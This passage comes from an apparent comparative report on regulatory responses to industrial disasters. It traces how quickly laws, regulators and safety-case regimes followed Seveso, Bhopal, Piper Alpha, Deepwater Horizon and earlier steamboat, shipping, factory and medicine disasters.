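Nobody died in the immediate aftermath of Seveso. Doctors identified 193 cases of chloracne, a skin disease, and about 3,300 animals died. Yet *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard engineering textbook, says that Seveso had in some ways a greater impact in continental Europe than Flixborough. The poison at Seveso reached families in their homes, while most of Flixborough's victims were workers on the site.

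After debates in the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers, the European Commission began drafting a law, but it took three years, until 16 July 1979, to produce a text. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the Major Accident Hazards* (1979) explains part of the delay. The nine member states had very different laws. Belgium's went back to a Napoleonic decree of 1810, Ireland had no general system, and Italy still relied on health laws of 1934. The Commission also held six full meetings with national experts and consulted the chemical industry's European association. The Netherlands, acting alone, moved faster. An explosion at Beek killed 14 people in 1975, and by 1977 Dutch law required firms to write detailed safety reports.

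The European Community also had no explicit power to legislate on the environment. The Commission justified the directive mainly by arguing that unequal safety rules distorted competition. The Council adopted it under two general treaty articles that required unanimity, so any government could block it, and France did for a time.

Within a year of the first Council discussion, ministers had broadly agreed on everything except cross-border duties. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, supported by the European Parliament, wanted a state with a hazardous plant to have responsibilities towards its neighbours. France worried that accepting this for chemicals would make it hard to refuse for its nuclear power stations, which the directive did not cover. According to IEEP, that argument took another 18 months. On 3 December 1981 ministers settled on an obligation to consult within "bilateral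 relations", and they formally adopted the directive on 24 June 1982.

The *Council Directive on the major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (Council of the European Communities, 1982) gave manufacturers a general duty to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. Manufacturers also had to be able to prove, at any time, that they had identified the hazards and trained and equipped their workers. Firms that held more than set quantities of listed substances had to send the authorities a file on the substances, the plant, how an accident could happen and the emergency plans. The authorities had to examine the file, ensure there was an emergency plan for the area outside the plant, and organise inspections. Governments had to ensure that people nearby knew the safety measures and what to do in an accident, which the residents of Seveso had not known.

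This was close to a safety case but weaker, because an existing plant could keep running without the regulator's acceptance of its file. Existing plants had to comply by 8 January 1985, but at first they only had to send the authorities a short declaration. They had until 8 July 1989, 156 months after the accident, to submit the full file. The French government thought this was too long and told its prefects to start applying some instructions at once, according to a circular published by Ineris, France's institute for industrial risk.

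Some governments missed the deadlines. In 1992 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Netherlands had not properly written the duty to inform the public into law. In 1997, 21 years after the Seveso accident in Italy, it ruled against the Italian government over emergency plans.

Amending the Seveso Directive was much quicker than creating it. After Bhopal, the Commission proposed lower thresholds for several substances, including methyl isocyanate, the chemical that had leaked there. The Council adopted the change in March 1987, 27 months after the disaster. A fire at a Sandoz warehouse in Basel polluted the Rhine in November 1986, and an amendment covering more warehouses followed two years later.

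### Bhopal, and a second leak in West Virginia

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, water got into a tank of liquid methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, and the chemical escaped as a gas over the city. Jasanoff's *Restoring reason*, which compares how countries learn from disasters, gives estimates of up to 3,500 deaths from the immediate effects and as many as 150,000 people permanently injured or disabled.

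Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia. It stopped production there while it investigated, and spokesmen for the company and the industry assured Americans that their plants were safer. The company restarted the unit in May 1985, after spending $5 million on safety equipment, including a computer model to predict where a leak would drift.

On 11 August a different chemical leaked at Institute. *Catastrophe and Control* (Roush, 1994), a doctoral thesis on technological disasters, traces the leak to a faulty batch of aldicarb oxime, a pesticide ingredient, that operators had moved into a spare tank ten days earlier. Steam leaking through valves slowly heated the batch, and the computer that monitored it did not display the temperature. The operators pumped out the tank but left about 500 gallons at the bottom, because the gauge that would have shown the remaining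 liquid was broken. The residue overheated and burst the safety valves.

The new computer model had no data on aldicarb oxime, so the operators chose the nearest match, methyl isocyanate, which is about ten times as toxic. The model predicted that the cloud would stay inside the plant. Partly because of this prediction and partly because gas had filled the control room, nobody warned the authorities for 19 minutes. By then the cloud had reached a residential neighbourhood, and 135 people went to hospital.

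The leak at Institute did a tiny fraction of the harm that Bhopal did, but it changed the American debate by ending the argument that such a leak could not happen in the United States. Robert Kennedy, who ran Union Carbide's chemicals and plastics business, called it a turning point and said, "It can happen here; it can happen anywhere." Legislators had introduced their bills seven months before the leak, so it did not put chemical safety on the agenda, but it may have saved the main disclosure provision, which survived in the House by one vote that December. Roush's evidence for this comes mostly from activists who had campaigned for the law, and they credited Bhopal at least as much.

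The North American responses came in this order:

| Response | Date | Months since Bhopal | What it obliged firms to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Chemical Process Safety | 1985 | 1–13 | Nothing |
| Responsible Care, Canada | 1985 | 1–13 | Follow a set of principles, if they belonged to the trade association |
| Right-to-know law | 17 October 1986 | 22 | Report stocks and releases of listed chemicals |
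| Responsible Care, United States | 1988 | 37–49 | Follow a set of principles, if they belonged to the trade association |
| Clean Air Act amendments | 15 November 1990 | 71 | Meet a general duty to prevent dangerous releases, with detailed rules to follow |
| Workplace process safety standard | 24 February 1992 | 87 | Analyse and control the hazards of each covered process |
| Chemical Safety Board opens | January 1998 | 157 | Nothing: the board investigates and recommends |
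| Deadline for first risk management plans | 21 June 1999 | 175 | Give the government accident scenarios and prevention plans |

### The voluntary programmes

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers, the profession's main society, set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985. Member companies fund the center, which publishes guidelines on topics such as finding hazards in a process. It is the first institution in the American timeline, but it is not an industry safety body like INPO because it does not carry out inspections.

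The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, began a programme the same year to encourage plant managers to plan for emergencies with local officials and selected residents. Two years later, only six states had working programmes.

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association started a more ambitious programme, Responsible Care, in 1985, and the American association adopted it in 1988. Companies had to accept the programme to belong to the association, which in the United States had 175 members. Its principles committed them to respond to community concerns, report hazards promptly and work with government on "responsible laws, regulations and standards". The American association then added codes of practice on subjects including process safety, transport and emergency response. At first each company assessed its own progress against the codes.

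The main difference from INPO was that chemical makers assessed themselves, while INPO inspected and ranked its members' plants. Chemical makers also had no regulator that could freeze their licences after another company's accident. The American association's president asked people to "track us" rather than trust the industry, but when campaigners contacted 192 members' plants in 1992, only 17 per cent answered all nine questions.

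### The right-to-know law

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act as part of a bill renewing Superfund, the waste clean-up programme that Love Canal had prompted. Superfund was about to expire, so Congress had to act. The act's supporters already had much of its design. Philadelphia had passed the first local right-to-know law in 1981, after a five-year campaign over cancer rates, and by 1984 some 20 states and more than 40 cities had similar laws. New Jersey had surveyed industry's chemicals in 1979, and a research group called INFORM proposed a national version of that survey in 1985.

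The law still met strong resistance from chemical companies, which lobbied against the reporting requirements, and from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which argued that its own voluntary programme was enough. John O'Connor, who founded the National Toxics Campaign Fund, delivered petitions with two million signatures. He told Roush that winning support for disclosure was easy because most people assumed they already had a right to the information.

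The US Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 required plants to report dangerous releases immediately and to tell new local planning committees about the hazardous chemicals they held. Larger users of 328 chemicals also had to report each year how much they had released, starting on 1 July 1988, and anyone could read the results. These annual reports mainly covered routine pollution, so a plant could file every form correctly while neglecting the maintenance of a methyl isocyanate tank.

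### The prevention rules

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 were the first federal law after Bhopal aimed at preventing such accidents. They came 71 months after the disaster, and the Seveso directive had taken the same time to within a few days. The amendments created a general duty to operate safely, which applied at once. They also required the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write a standard to protect workers, and the EPA to write one to protect people outside the plant.

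OSHA's standard came first, taking effect in May 1992, though companies had until May 1997 to finish their hazard analyses. It requires employers to analyse each dangerous process, write operating procedures, maintain equipment, and review any change to the plant before making it, a review that might have stopped the modification at Flixborough. The EPA was slower. In 1993 it was still studying how to carry out its part, which Congress had expected to cover some 140,000 sites. It issued the rule in 1996, and companies' first plans were due in June 1999, fourteen and a half years after Bhopal.

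Bhopal and a later accident in Texas both contributed to these rules. In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. OSHA proposed its standard nine months later and issued the final version 28 months after the explosion.

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, 71 months after Bhopal, on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board. Its job was to investigate accidents independently of the agencies that wrote the rules. The Clinton administration thought the EPA and OSHA could investigate accidents themselves and did not want to pay for a third body. Congress eventually provided the money, but the board did not begin work until January 1998, 157 months after Bhopal.

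### Why the weakest measures came first

A trade association can adopt a code as soon as its members agree, and they had a reason to agree quickly because stricter rules were likely and a voluntary programme might soften them. Not every firm opposed regulation. Weinstein, a federal judge, observes in the 1986 article *Preliminary Reflections on the Law's Reaction to Disasters* that industry mostly supported new efforts to reduce risks. But it is much easier to support regulation in general than to agree on what it should require.

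A legislature can require disclosure without much engineering knowledge. Congress did not have to know how to store methyl isocyanate safely to make firms report how much they had. To write a prevention rule, however, officials had to decide which substances and quantities to cover and what thousands of very different plants should do. Weinstein notes that after Bhopal federal officials found very little data for assessing the risk of toxic leaks. The EPA published a list of about 400 dangerous chemicals in November 1985, almost a year after the disaster.

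The slower work also had to continue after the public lost interest. Ahearne, in *Three Mile Island and Bhopal*, drew on his time at the NRC to estimate that congressional and press interest in Three Mile Island halved in about a year. If interest in Bhopal had faded at the same rate, about a quarter would have remained when Congress passed the right-to-know law and less than 2 per cent when it passed the 1990 amendments. This rough estimate suggests that the prevention rules needed help from later accidents and from a Clean Air Act bill that Congress was passing for other reasons. Mitchell, in *Signposts on the road to recovery*, wrote that successful disaster laws usually pass within weeks or months, but none of the main chemical laws passed that quickly.

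In Europe, however, a provision on what governments had to disclose to neighbouring countries held up the Seveso directive for 18 months, although ministers had settled the duties on manufacturers long before. The number of parties with a veto, and how much each had to lose, explains this delay better than the type of rule does.

### India

India legislated faster than the United States, and on paper its plants had duties to prevent major accidents before American plants had comparable federal ones. In March 1985 it passed the Bhopal Act, which gave the government the sole right to represent the victims in compensation claims. The Environment (Protection) Act, passed in May 1986 and in force from that November, let the central government set standards, inspect plants and close them. The 1987 amendment to the Factories Act required companies running hazardous processes to prepare emergency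 plans and tell workers, officials and nearby residents about the dangers. Rules issued in 1989 required safety reports much like those in the Seveso directive.

India did not get a new body that could enforce those duties effectively. Enforcement in factories stayed largely with the states' existing inspectors, and Indian companies formed no body like INPO. American manufacturers had set up their programmes because they feared American voters and legislators. Deaths in India mattered to them mostly as a sign of what might happen at home.

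The Indian government also spent much of its effort on compensation. It represented the victims as well as being the regulator, and Indian investors, including state institutions, owned almost half of the subsidiary that ran the plant. A New York court refused to hear the case, leaving it to Indian courts. Union Carbide settled for $470 million in 1989, so no court ruled on how far a parent company was responsible for safety at a foreign plant.

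The parties also disagreed about what had gone wrong. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by an employee, while its critics blamed negligence or an unjust global economy. Jasanoff argues that in India the main participants never came to accept one account of the accident and of what to do about it. This made it harder to say which institution had failed and needed replacing.

Mitchell suggests another reason, that poorer countries have fewer ways to revive interest in an old disaster, such as lawsuits and new scientific findings. He bases this on Iran and says he cannot tell whether it holds elsewhere. His explanation does not fit Bhopal well, because survivors kept up their campaign for decades, and one hunger strike in Delhi persuaded the government to accept that they could sue over pollution around the plant. They mainly demanded money, medical care and the punishment of those responsible.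 When Jasanoff visited in 2004, the government was just releasing the last instalment of the settlement.

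## How did reform after Piper Alpha compare with reform after Deepwater Horizon?

India and the United States passed different laws after the Bhopal gas leak. Offshore oil allows a cleaner comparison, because two rich countries each had a disaster. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 men. On 20 April 2010, a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well, wrecked the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11. In both countries, the office that enforced safety rules also handled the licences or leases to drill.

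After Piper Alpha, Britain waited 28 months for a public inquiry to report, then replaced both its regulator and its way of regulating. The US government ordered the break-up of its regulator 29 days after Deepwater Horizon and issued new rules within six months. But it mostly kept its old way of regulating, and Congress passed no law on drilling safety.

| Months from the accident | Piper Alpha (6 July 1988) | Deepwater Horizon (20 April 2010) |
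|---|---|---|
| Time to first institution | 33: Offshore Safety Division, April 1991 | 2: interim bureau, 18 June 2010. 17: its two successors, 1 October 2011 |
| Time to law | 6–18: emergency valve rules, 1989. 52: safety case regulations, 16 November 1992 | 6: drilling safety and safety management rules, October 2010 |
| Time to force | 65: safety cases due for existing installations, November 1993. 89: no operating without an accepted case, 30 November 1995 | 6: drilling safety rule. 19: safety management programmes, 15 November 2011 |

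The second British figure for time to law is more useful because it counts to the 1992 regulations, which are the reform people associate with Piper Alpha. The 1989 rules, which made operators fit emergency shut-off valves to pipelines, were worthwhile but narrow.

### The rules Britain already had

The crew of Piper Alpha used a permit-to-work system, a set of forms meant to stop anyone from starting equipment that was still under repair. The system broke down at a shift change, and workers started equipment before its maintenance was complete. Gas escaped and exploded. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, lists what made the disaster worse. Two neighbouring platforms fed the fire by continuing to pump oil and gas into the pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha. The first explosion knocked out the emergency systems.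 The platform's manager did nothing effective to save lives, and many men stayed in the accommodation block because nobody told them to get out however they could.

Britain already had rules for offshore platforms before Piper Alpha. When the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in December 1965, killing 13 men, the government had only licence conditions and an industry code with no legal force. Parliament passed an Act in 1971 to allow detailed regulations, and officials took until 1980 to finish writing them. The regulations on controlling wells came last, after several of the largest platforms had started production.

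On land, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 had taken the opposite approach. It gave employers general duties, let them decide how to meet those duties, and put one regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in charge. Ministers applied part of the Act offshore but kept the detailed regulations, and they left the energy department's Petroleum Engineering Division to enforce both.

A committee under J. H. Burgoyne reviewed this arrangement after a blowout in the Norwegian sector in 1977. Its members saw the inconsistency, but in 1980 the majority recommended leaving the energy department in charge. Two members dissented, worrying about the "possibility of shared values" between the regulator and the industry. Paterson thinks the committee missed an opportunity, and the figures Labour's Frank Dobson gave the Commons after the disaster support that view. He said the department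 had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations (Hansard, 1990). John Wakeham, the energy secretary, replied that the government had followed its expert committee in 1980 and was doing so again.

### From the inquiry to the new regulator

The government set up a public inquiry on 13 July 1988, one week after the fire, under Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge. During the inquiry, ministers made the valve rules and gave offshore workers the right to elect safety representatives. Companies also acted before it ended. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* cites an estimate by the operators' association that its members would have spent £750 million on safety by the end of 1990.

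Cullen found that Occidental, which ran the platform, had been unprepared for a major emergency and had a superficial attitude to the risk. He was equally critical of the government's inspections, calling them "superficial to the point of being of little use as a test of safety". Two of his 106 recommendations reshaped the system. One was to move responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department to a separate division of the HSE, and the other was to require each operator to convince that division, in writing, that its installation was safe. Wakeham published the report on 12 November 1990 and accepted every recommendation the same day.

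The move itself was quick. Wakeham told MPs that the government could transfer the work by administrative action, without waiting for a new Act (Hansard, 1991), and the HSE's Offshore Safety Division opened at the beginning of April 1991, less than five months after the report. The inquiry took up 28 of the 33 months between the disaster and the opening of the new regulator. The government could have moved the inspectors in the summer of 1988, but without Cullen's account of what was wrong with the inspections.

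The division's budget was also to rise, from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95, according to *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992). Under Barrell, who ran the division, its staff grew in a year from about 100 to 226, including 108 inspectors, and he was aiming for about 400.

Parliament passed the *Offshore Safety Act* on 6 March 1992, 44 months after the disaster. It extended the 1974 Act fully to offshore work and let ministers replace the old detailed regulations. The main new regulations followed in November. Operators had already told Cullen that they wanted a single regulator and formal safety assessments, so the government was not forcing either idea on them. Companies did complain about the amount of paperwork, and some thought the regulator did not need to approve each document.

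### How a safety case works

Under a prescriptive system, the regulator writes down what a safe platform must have and sends inspectors to check. Everyone knows what the law requires, and an inspector can prove a breach. Cullen objected that managers tend to stop thinking once they have satisfied a list of requirements, and that a list deals with items one at a time, whereas Piper Alpha's crew died because several failures combined. The platform's automatic fire pumps, for instance, were on manual control that night. An operator can satisfy a rule that requires fire pumps by installing them, without working out whether they will start after an explosion.

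A safety case makes the operator do that working out. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1992) list what the document must cover, including the layout of the installation, the greatest number of people on board, the equipment that controls the wells, the pipelines, and the arrangements for detecting gas and protecting people from fire. In outline, the operator has to:

1. identify every hazard that could cause a major accident;
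2. estimate the risk from each one, using numerical methods where the hazard is serious;
3. show that it has reduced the risks to the lowest level that is "reasonably practicable";
4. show that people could shelter from a fire and then escape;
5. show that its management system will keep all this true, and that someone independent of the line managers audits it.

Under the "reasonably practicable" standard in British law, an operator may leave a risk in place if the time, trouble and cost of removing it are out of all proportion to the risk. The operator, not the regulator, has to prove this.

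The operator then submits the case to the HSE and may not run the installation until the HSE accepts it. Chemical plants under the Seveso directive did not need this acceptance. Barrell explained that companies on land only had to supply information, whereas offshore operators had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate. He thought it would make no sense to require a demonstration without judging it. He also pointed out that a worker on a platform cannot simply run away from a fire.

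The HSE required operators to solve some problems before it would accept their safety cases. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) counted 13 notes sent to operators about such problems by March 1995, and 575 more about problems that might prevent acceptance. As a result, some operators changed equipment or improved the fire protection on escape routes. Once the HSE has accepted a case, the company that wrote it must follow its procedures and can face criminal charges if it doesn't. The 1992 regulations also made operators revise and resubmit their cases every three years.

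Britain kept some specific requirements, as Cullen had expected, and ministers added regulations on fire, evacuation and well design during the 1990s. Most of these new regulations set a goal and left the method to the operator. Wakeham justified this by arguing that safety aims on a crowded platform often conflict, so a fixed rule that helps one can harm another.

The safety case system has known weaknesses. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* warns that acceptance of a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe", only that the operator has made a reasoned argument. Companies often hired consultants for the risk calculations, so their own managers learned less than Cullen had hoped. The HSE decided that each three-yearly resubmission was adding less than the last, and in 2005 it replaced them with a thorough review every five years. An inspection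 programme covering about 100 installations, which reported in 2007, then found that maintenance quality varied widely, even between one company's platforms, and that the condition of pipes and valves was declining. Operators who kept their safety cases up to date should have caught these problems themselves.

Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, went further and suggested that BP's experience of safety cases in the North Sea may have encouraged the attitude to risk it took to the Gulf of Mexico. Paterson disagrees. He argues that no regulator can know enough to write complete rules for an industry this complicated, but that a regulator can look for what the companies have overlooked. The 2007 findings fit his view fairly well, since inspectors discovered the decline. They also show that how well a safety case works depends on the inspectors who go and check it.

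The early evidence that the regime reduced danger is encouraging but indirect. In 13 accepted or submitted cases that contained enough data, the HSE compared the operators' own estimates of risk before and after their planned improvements. Expected deaths across the 13 installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. These figures are calculated risks, not accident counts, and the HSE said other changes since Piper Alpha had probably contributed. Of 21 companies interviewed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, while ten of the rest gave more credit to Cullen's report. Companies had started following his recommendations before the law required it, so the time from the accident to the legal deadline overstates how long the change took.

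### Deepwater Horizon: the regulator goes first

The Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing a deep exploration well called Macondo for BP. The cement at the bottom failed to hold back the oil and gas, the crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed the failure, and the well blew out. President Barack Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which blamed mistakes by BP and two contractors: Halliburton, which supplied the cement, and Transocean, which owned the rig. More than four million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well on 15 July, so Americans watched the disaster for 87 days. Piper Alpha had burned within hours, and most of its victims were workers far from shore.

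Deepwater Horizon's regulator, the Minerals Management Service, was part of the Department of the Interior. It sold drilling leases, collected the government's revenue from them and policed safety. On 19 May, while oil was still flowing and before anyone had established why the well had failed, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service split into three bodies, one for each job. On 18 June he renamed it the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, and soon brought in Michael Bromwich, a former federal prosecutor, to run it.

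The revenue office separated from the interim bureau in October 2010. On 1 October 2011, the rest split into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which inspects rigs and enforces the rules. The interim bureau, like West Germany's reactor ministry, mostly took over existing powers, so seventeen months is the fairer figure for time to first institution.

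The new rules came before the new agencies. Before the blowout, the federal government had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and none for the type of pressure test that the crew misread. In October 2010 the interim bureau issued a drilling safety rule, effective immediately, that covered well design, cementing, pressure tests and blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency.

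The same month, the bureau issued its Safety and Environmental Management Systems rule, which required every offshore operator to have a written programme for identifying hazards, managing changes, training workers and auditing the results. Operators had until 15 November 2011 to comply. The regulator could move this fast because it already had a proposal. It had been trying to make such programmes compulsory since early in the previous decade, but the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, had resisted. The rule drew on a voluntary practice that the API had written in 1993.

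The presidential commission reported on 11 January 2011, nine months after the accident, taking less than a third as long as Cullen had. It could not compel testimony because the Senate did not pass a bill granting that power, which the House of Representatives had approved 420 to 1. The commission wanted an independent safety authority, but the new safety bureau remained under the Interior Department's political leadership. The last major rule of the period, on well control, came out in April 2016, 72 months after the accident. It set stricter standards for blowout preventers and well design and required operators to monitor some wells in real time from shore. It took effect that July, though companies had several more years to install some of the equipment.

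### What Congress passed

Congress did not pass an offshore drilling safety law after Deepwater Horizon. On 30 July 2010 the House approved, by 209 votes to 193, a bill that would have written the break-up of the old regulator into law and removed the limit on what companies pay in damages after a spill, but the Senate never voted on it.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 set that limit. A company responsible for an offshore spill had to pay the whole cost of removing the oil, but its liability for economic and other damages was capped at $75 million unless it had been grossly negligent or broken a federal regulation. BP's costs ran to tens of billions of dollars. Members of Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10 billion or abolishing it. According to *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the commission's chapter on the industry, the effort stalled when they learned how it might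 affect smaller companies in the Gulf, which feared they could not afford the insurance. The Interior Department raised the cap to about $134 million in 2014, mainly to account for inflation.

The main law that Congress did pass was the RESTORE Act, which Obama signed in July 2012. It sends 80 per cent of the spill's civil penalties under the Clean Water Act to the Gulf states and to restoration projects. The money helped the places that the oil had damaged, but the law did nothing to prevent another blowout.

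After the Exxon Valdez spill, only Congress could settle who should pay. In 2010 the Interior Department could act alone, and by the autumn it had broken up the regulator and issued its rules. That probably made legislation look less urgent, and in November Republicans, who had mostly voted against the House bill, won control of the House. The European Union, by contrast, adopted an offshore safety directive after the American accident (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The directive was adopted in June 2013, 38 months after the blowout, and requires a document much like a safety case across EU waters.

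### Why there is no INPO for oil

The commission studied INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, and saw good reasons to think oil companies could create something similar. One company's accident had damaged the reputation of all the others. The companies had plenty of money. They also drilled on public property, so the government could make membership of a safety institute a condition of a lease. The size of the task looked manageable at first, because there were about as many exploratory rigs as nuclear sites.

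But it listed several obstacles. Nuclear companies run a small number of reactor designs at fixed sites, while drilling companies move from place to place and keep changing their equipment. Much of that equipment gives a company an advantage over its rivals, and Bromwich warned that firms might not want inspectors on loan from competitors to see proprietary technology. Executives also worried that joint safety work could expose them to antitrust claims. The industry ranges from global oil companies to small independents and drilling contractors, which makes agreement harder.

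The commission's bluntest criticism was of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote the industry's technical standards and was also its chief lobbyist. The government adopted many of those standards as regulations. An industry representative told the commission that the API's safety proposals had come to express the "lowest common denominator", a standard that almost any operator could meet. The commission concluded that a safety institute had to be separate from the API.

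In March 2011, two months after the report, the API set up the Center for Offshore Safety as part of its own organisation, although the commission had told the industry to keep the API, a lobbying association, out of such a body. The centre promotes safety management systems and audits of them.

Some of the obstacles the commission identified look less decisive given the nuclear industry's experience. INPO also had to work around antitrust law, and the commission cited Rees's finding that before Three Mile Island each nuclear utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". An industry that was fragmented before an accident can evidently still cooperate after it.

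Liability is a more likely explanation, although the commission did not list it among the differences. By 2010, any company that left INPO had to prove to the nuclear operators' mutual insurer that its oversight was equally good, and none had ever left. Offshore, a few of the largest companies could cover the cost of a major accident themselves, smaller ones relied on the liability cap, and a mutual fund had been proposed but not created. BP, its partners in the well and its contractors paid for the spill, while rivals with no part in the well owed none of the claims.

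In late May 2010 the government stopped deepwater drilling for all companies, including those with no connection to BP, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had frozen licences in 1979. This shared penalty was not enough to create an equivalent of INPO. One difference from 1979 is that the Interior Department lifted the moratorium on 12 October, after less than five months and before the industry had agreed on any body to inspect its members. The government never required companies to form such a body before they could drill again. In July 2010, four large companies jointly founded the Marine Well Containment Company and pledged $1 billion for equipment to cap a future blowout, which would limit the damage from an accident but not make one less likely.

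### Quick to reorganise, slow to change?

Critics of the American response often say that the government quickly reorganized its offices but left the substance of regulation alone. Paterson wrote in 2011 that the United States had already copied Britain's reform of its regulator after Piper Alpha, which separated safety from the promotion of oil production, but had not decided whether to change how it regulated.

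The dates only partly support the criticism. The first substantive rules came six months after the blowout, before the new agencies, and closed specific gaps that had contributed to it. Even after the moratorium ended, the interim bureau approved no new deepwater well of the kind the moratorium had covered until 28 February 2011, because companies first had to show that they could meet the new standards and contain a blowout. Britain did not have its safety case rules, or anything comparable, until 52 months after Piper Alpha, and did not make an accepted case compulsory until month 89. The American well control rule, usually the main example of slowness, was in force within 75 months of Deepwater Horizon.

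The criticism is stronger on what the rules required of companies. An American operator had to write a safety management programme but did not have to persuade the regulator to accept it before drilling, whereas a British operator had to persuade the regulator for every installation. The American requirements came largely from the industry's own recommended practice, which was by then 17 years old. Companies could use their own staff to audit the programme until a second rule in 2013 required outside auditors.

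The Deepwater Horizon commission reported that between 2004 and 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. It took this as evidence that regulation and company culture matter more than the nature of the work. Differences between companies alone would be hard put to explain so large a gap. But the European figures include Norway and the Netherlands as well as Britain, and the water, wells and contractors also differed, so we cannot attribute the gap to the safety case.

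The United States moved faster because the Interior Department regulated by detailed rules, so it could respond to a failed cement job with a rule about cement. In Britain, Cullen had concluded that adding rules was part of the problem, and acting on that conclusion took new legislation, several hundred new staff and years of work by every operator. The British changes rested on an Act of Parliament, while the American ones were departmental orders and rules that a later administration could rewrite without Congress. The Trump administration began revising the well control rule within a year of its taking effect.

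## What does the wider record show, including disasters that changed little?

The nine nuclear, chemical and oil accidents described so far are too few to show how long reform usually takes. Eleven more disasters, from steam power, shipping, clothing factories, medicines, aviation and housing, bring the total to twenty. Two of the twenty drew separate responses from different countries, so there are 23 responses to time. Half of these responses produced a law within 17 months, though firms often had years longer to comply. But most of these disasters are well known because a reform followed, and adding even a few accidents that changed little makes reform look slower and its timing much less certain.

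### Steam boilers and ships

On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Congress passed the first federal safety law ten weeks later, on 7 July. The Senate had already passed a bill that year at President Van Buren's urging, and Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, credit the Moselle with moving the House. The law was weak. Local judges appointed the inspectors, boat owners paid them $5 a visit, and the inspectors were given no standard for what made a boiler safe.

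Congress replaced it with a much stricter law on 30 August 1852. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note on what early safety laws can teach AI regulators, stresses that this was only 33 days after the wreck of the Henry Clay on the Hudson River, but the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven boiler explosions on steamboats in the previous eight months. Because there is no single disaster to count from, the calculations below exclude the 1852 law.

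Safety rules for boilers on land took much longer. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state passed an inspection law in 1907, after engineers helped overcome manufacturers' complaints about "needless government interference", and its new Board of Boiler Rules published detailed requirements in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national boiler code in 1915, ten years after the explosion, and most states later made it law, according to ASME's *Engineering History*.

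A near miss produced the first American radio law. When the liner Republic sank after a collision in January 1909, a wireless distress call brought other ships in time to save 1,200 people. Congress responded in June 1910 by requiring many passenger ships to carry a radio and an operator, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Congress Passes First American Radio Law*. Newspapers celebrated the rescue, but few people heard of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

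The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. On 23 July Congress amended the radio law to require a continuous radio watch and at least two operators, and ocean-going ships had to comply from 1 October. US Navy cruisers began looking for icebergs almost at once, and the International Ice Patrol dates from 1913. The main treaty took longer and achieved less at first. Thirteen countries met in London to negotiate it, and agreed to require a lifeboat place for everyone on board. They signed it in January 1914, but only five ratified it, according to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*. *History of life-saving appliances requirements*, from the UN's International Maritime Organization, adds that the First World War kept the treaty from coming into force. Governments adopted a replacement in 1929.

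### Clothing factories

A fire at the Triangle Waist Company in New York killed 146 workers on 25 March 1911, many of them trapped behind illegally locked exits. On 30 June the state created a Factory Investigating Commission, whose chairman and vice-chairman were powerful legislators. The commission submitted 17 bills, and 13 became law between 1912 and 1914, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*. This report does not count the commission as a new safety institution because it was a temporary inquiry, like the Kemeny Commission after Three Mile Island.

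The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. Within three weeks, Western clothing brands and trade unions had begun signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a legally binding agreement that funded independent inspections of the brands' supplier factories. Parliament amended the labour law that July. One of the amended law's main safety provisions, a joint committee of managers and workers in each larger factory, depended on detailed rules that the government did not issue until September 2015.

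### Medicines

In the autumn of 1937 more than 100 Americans, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide. The manufacturer had dissolved a useful drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and had tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for safety. The law did not require safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). A bill to replace the old law had been stuck in Congress for five years. After the deaths, legislators added a section on new drugs, and President Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June 1938, eight months after the first public warnings.

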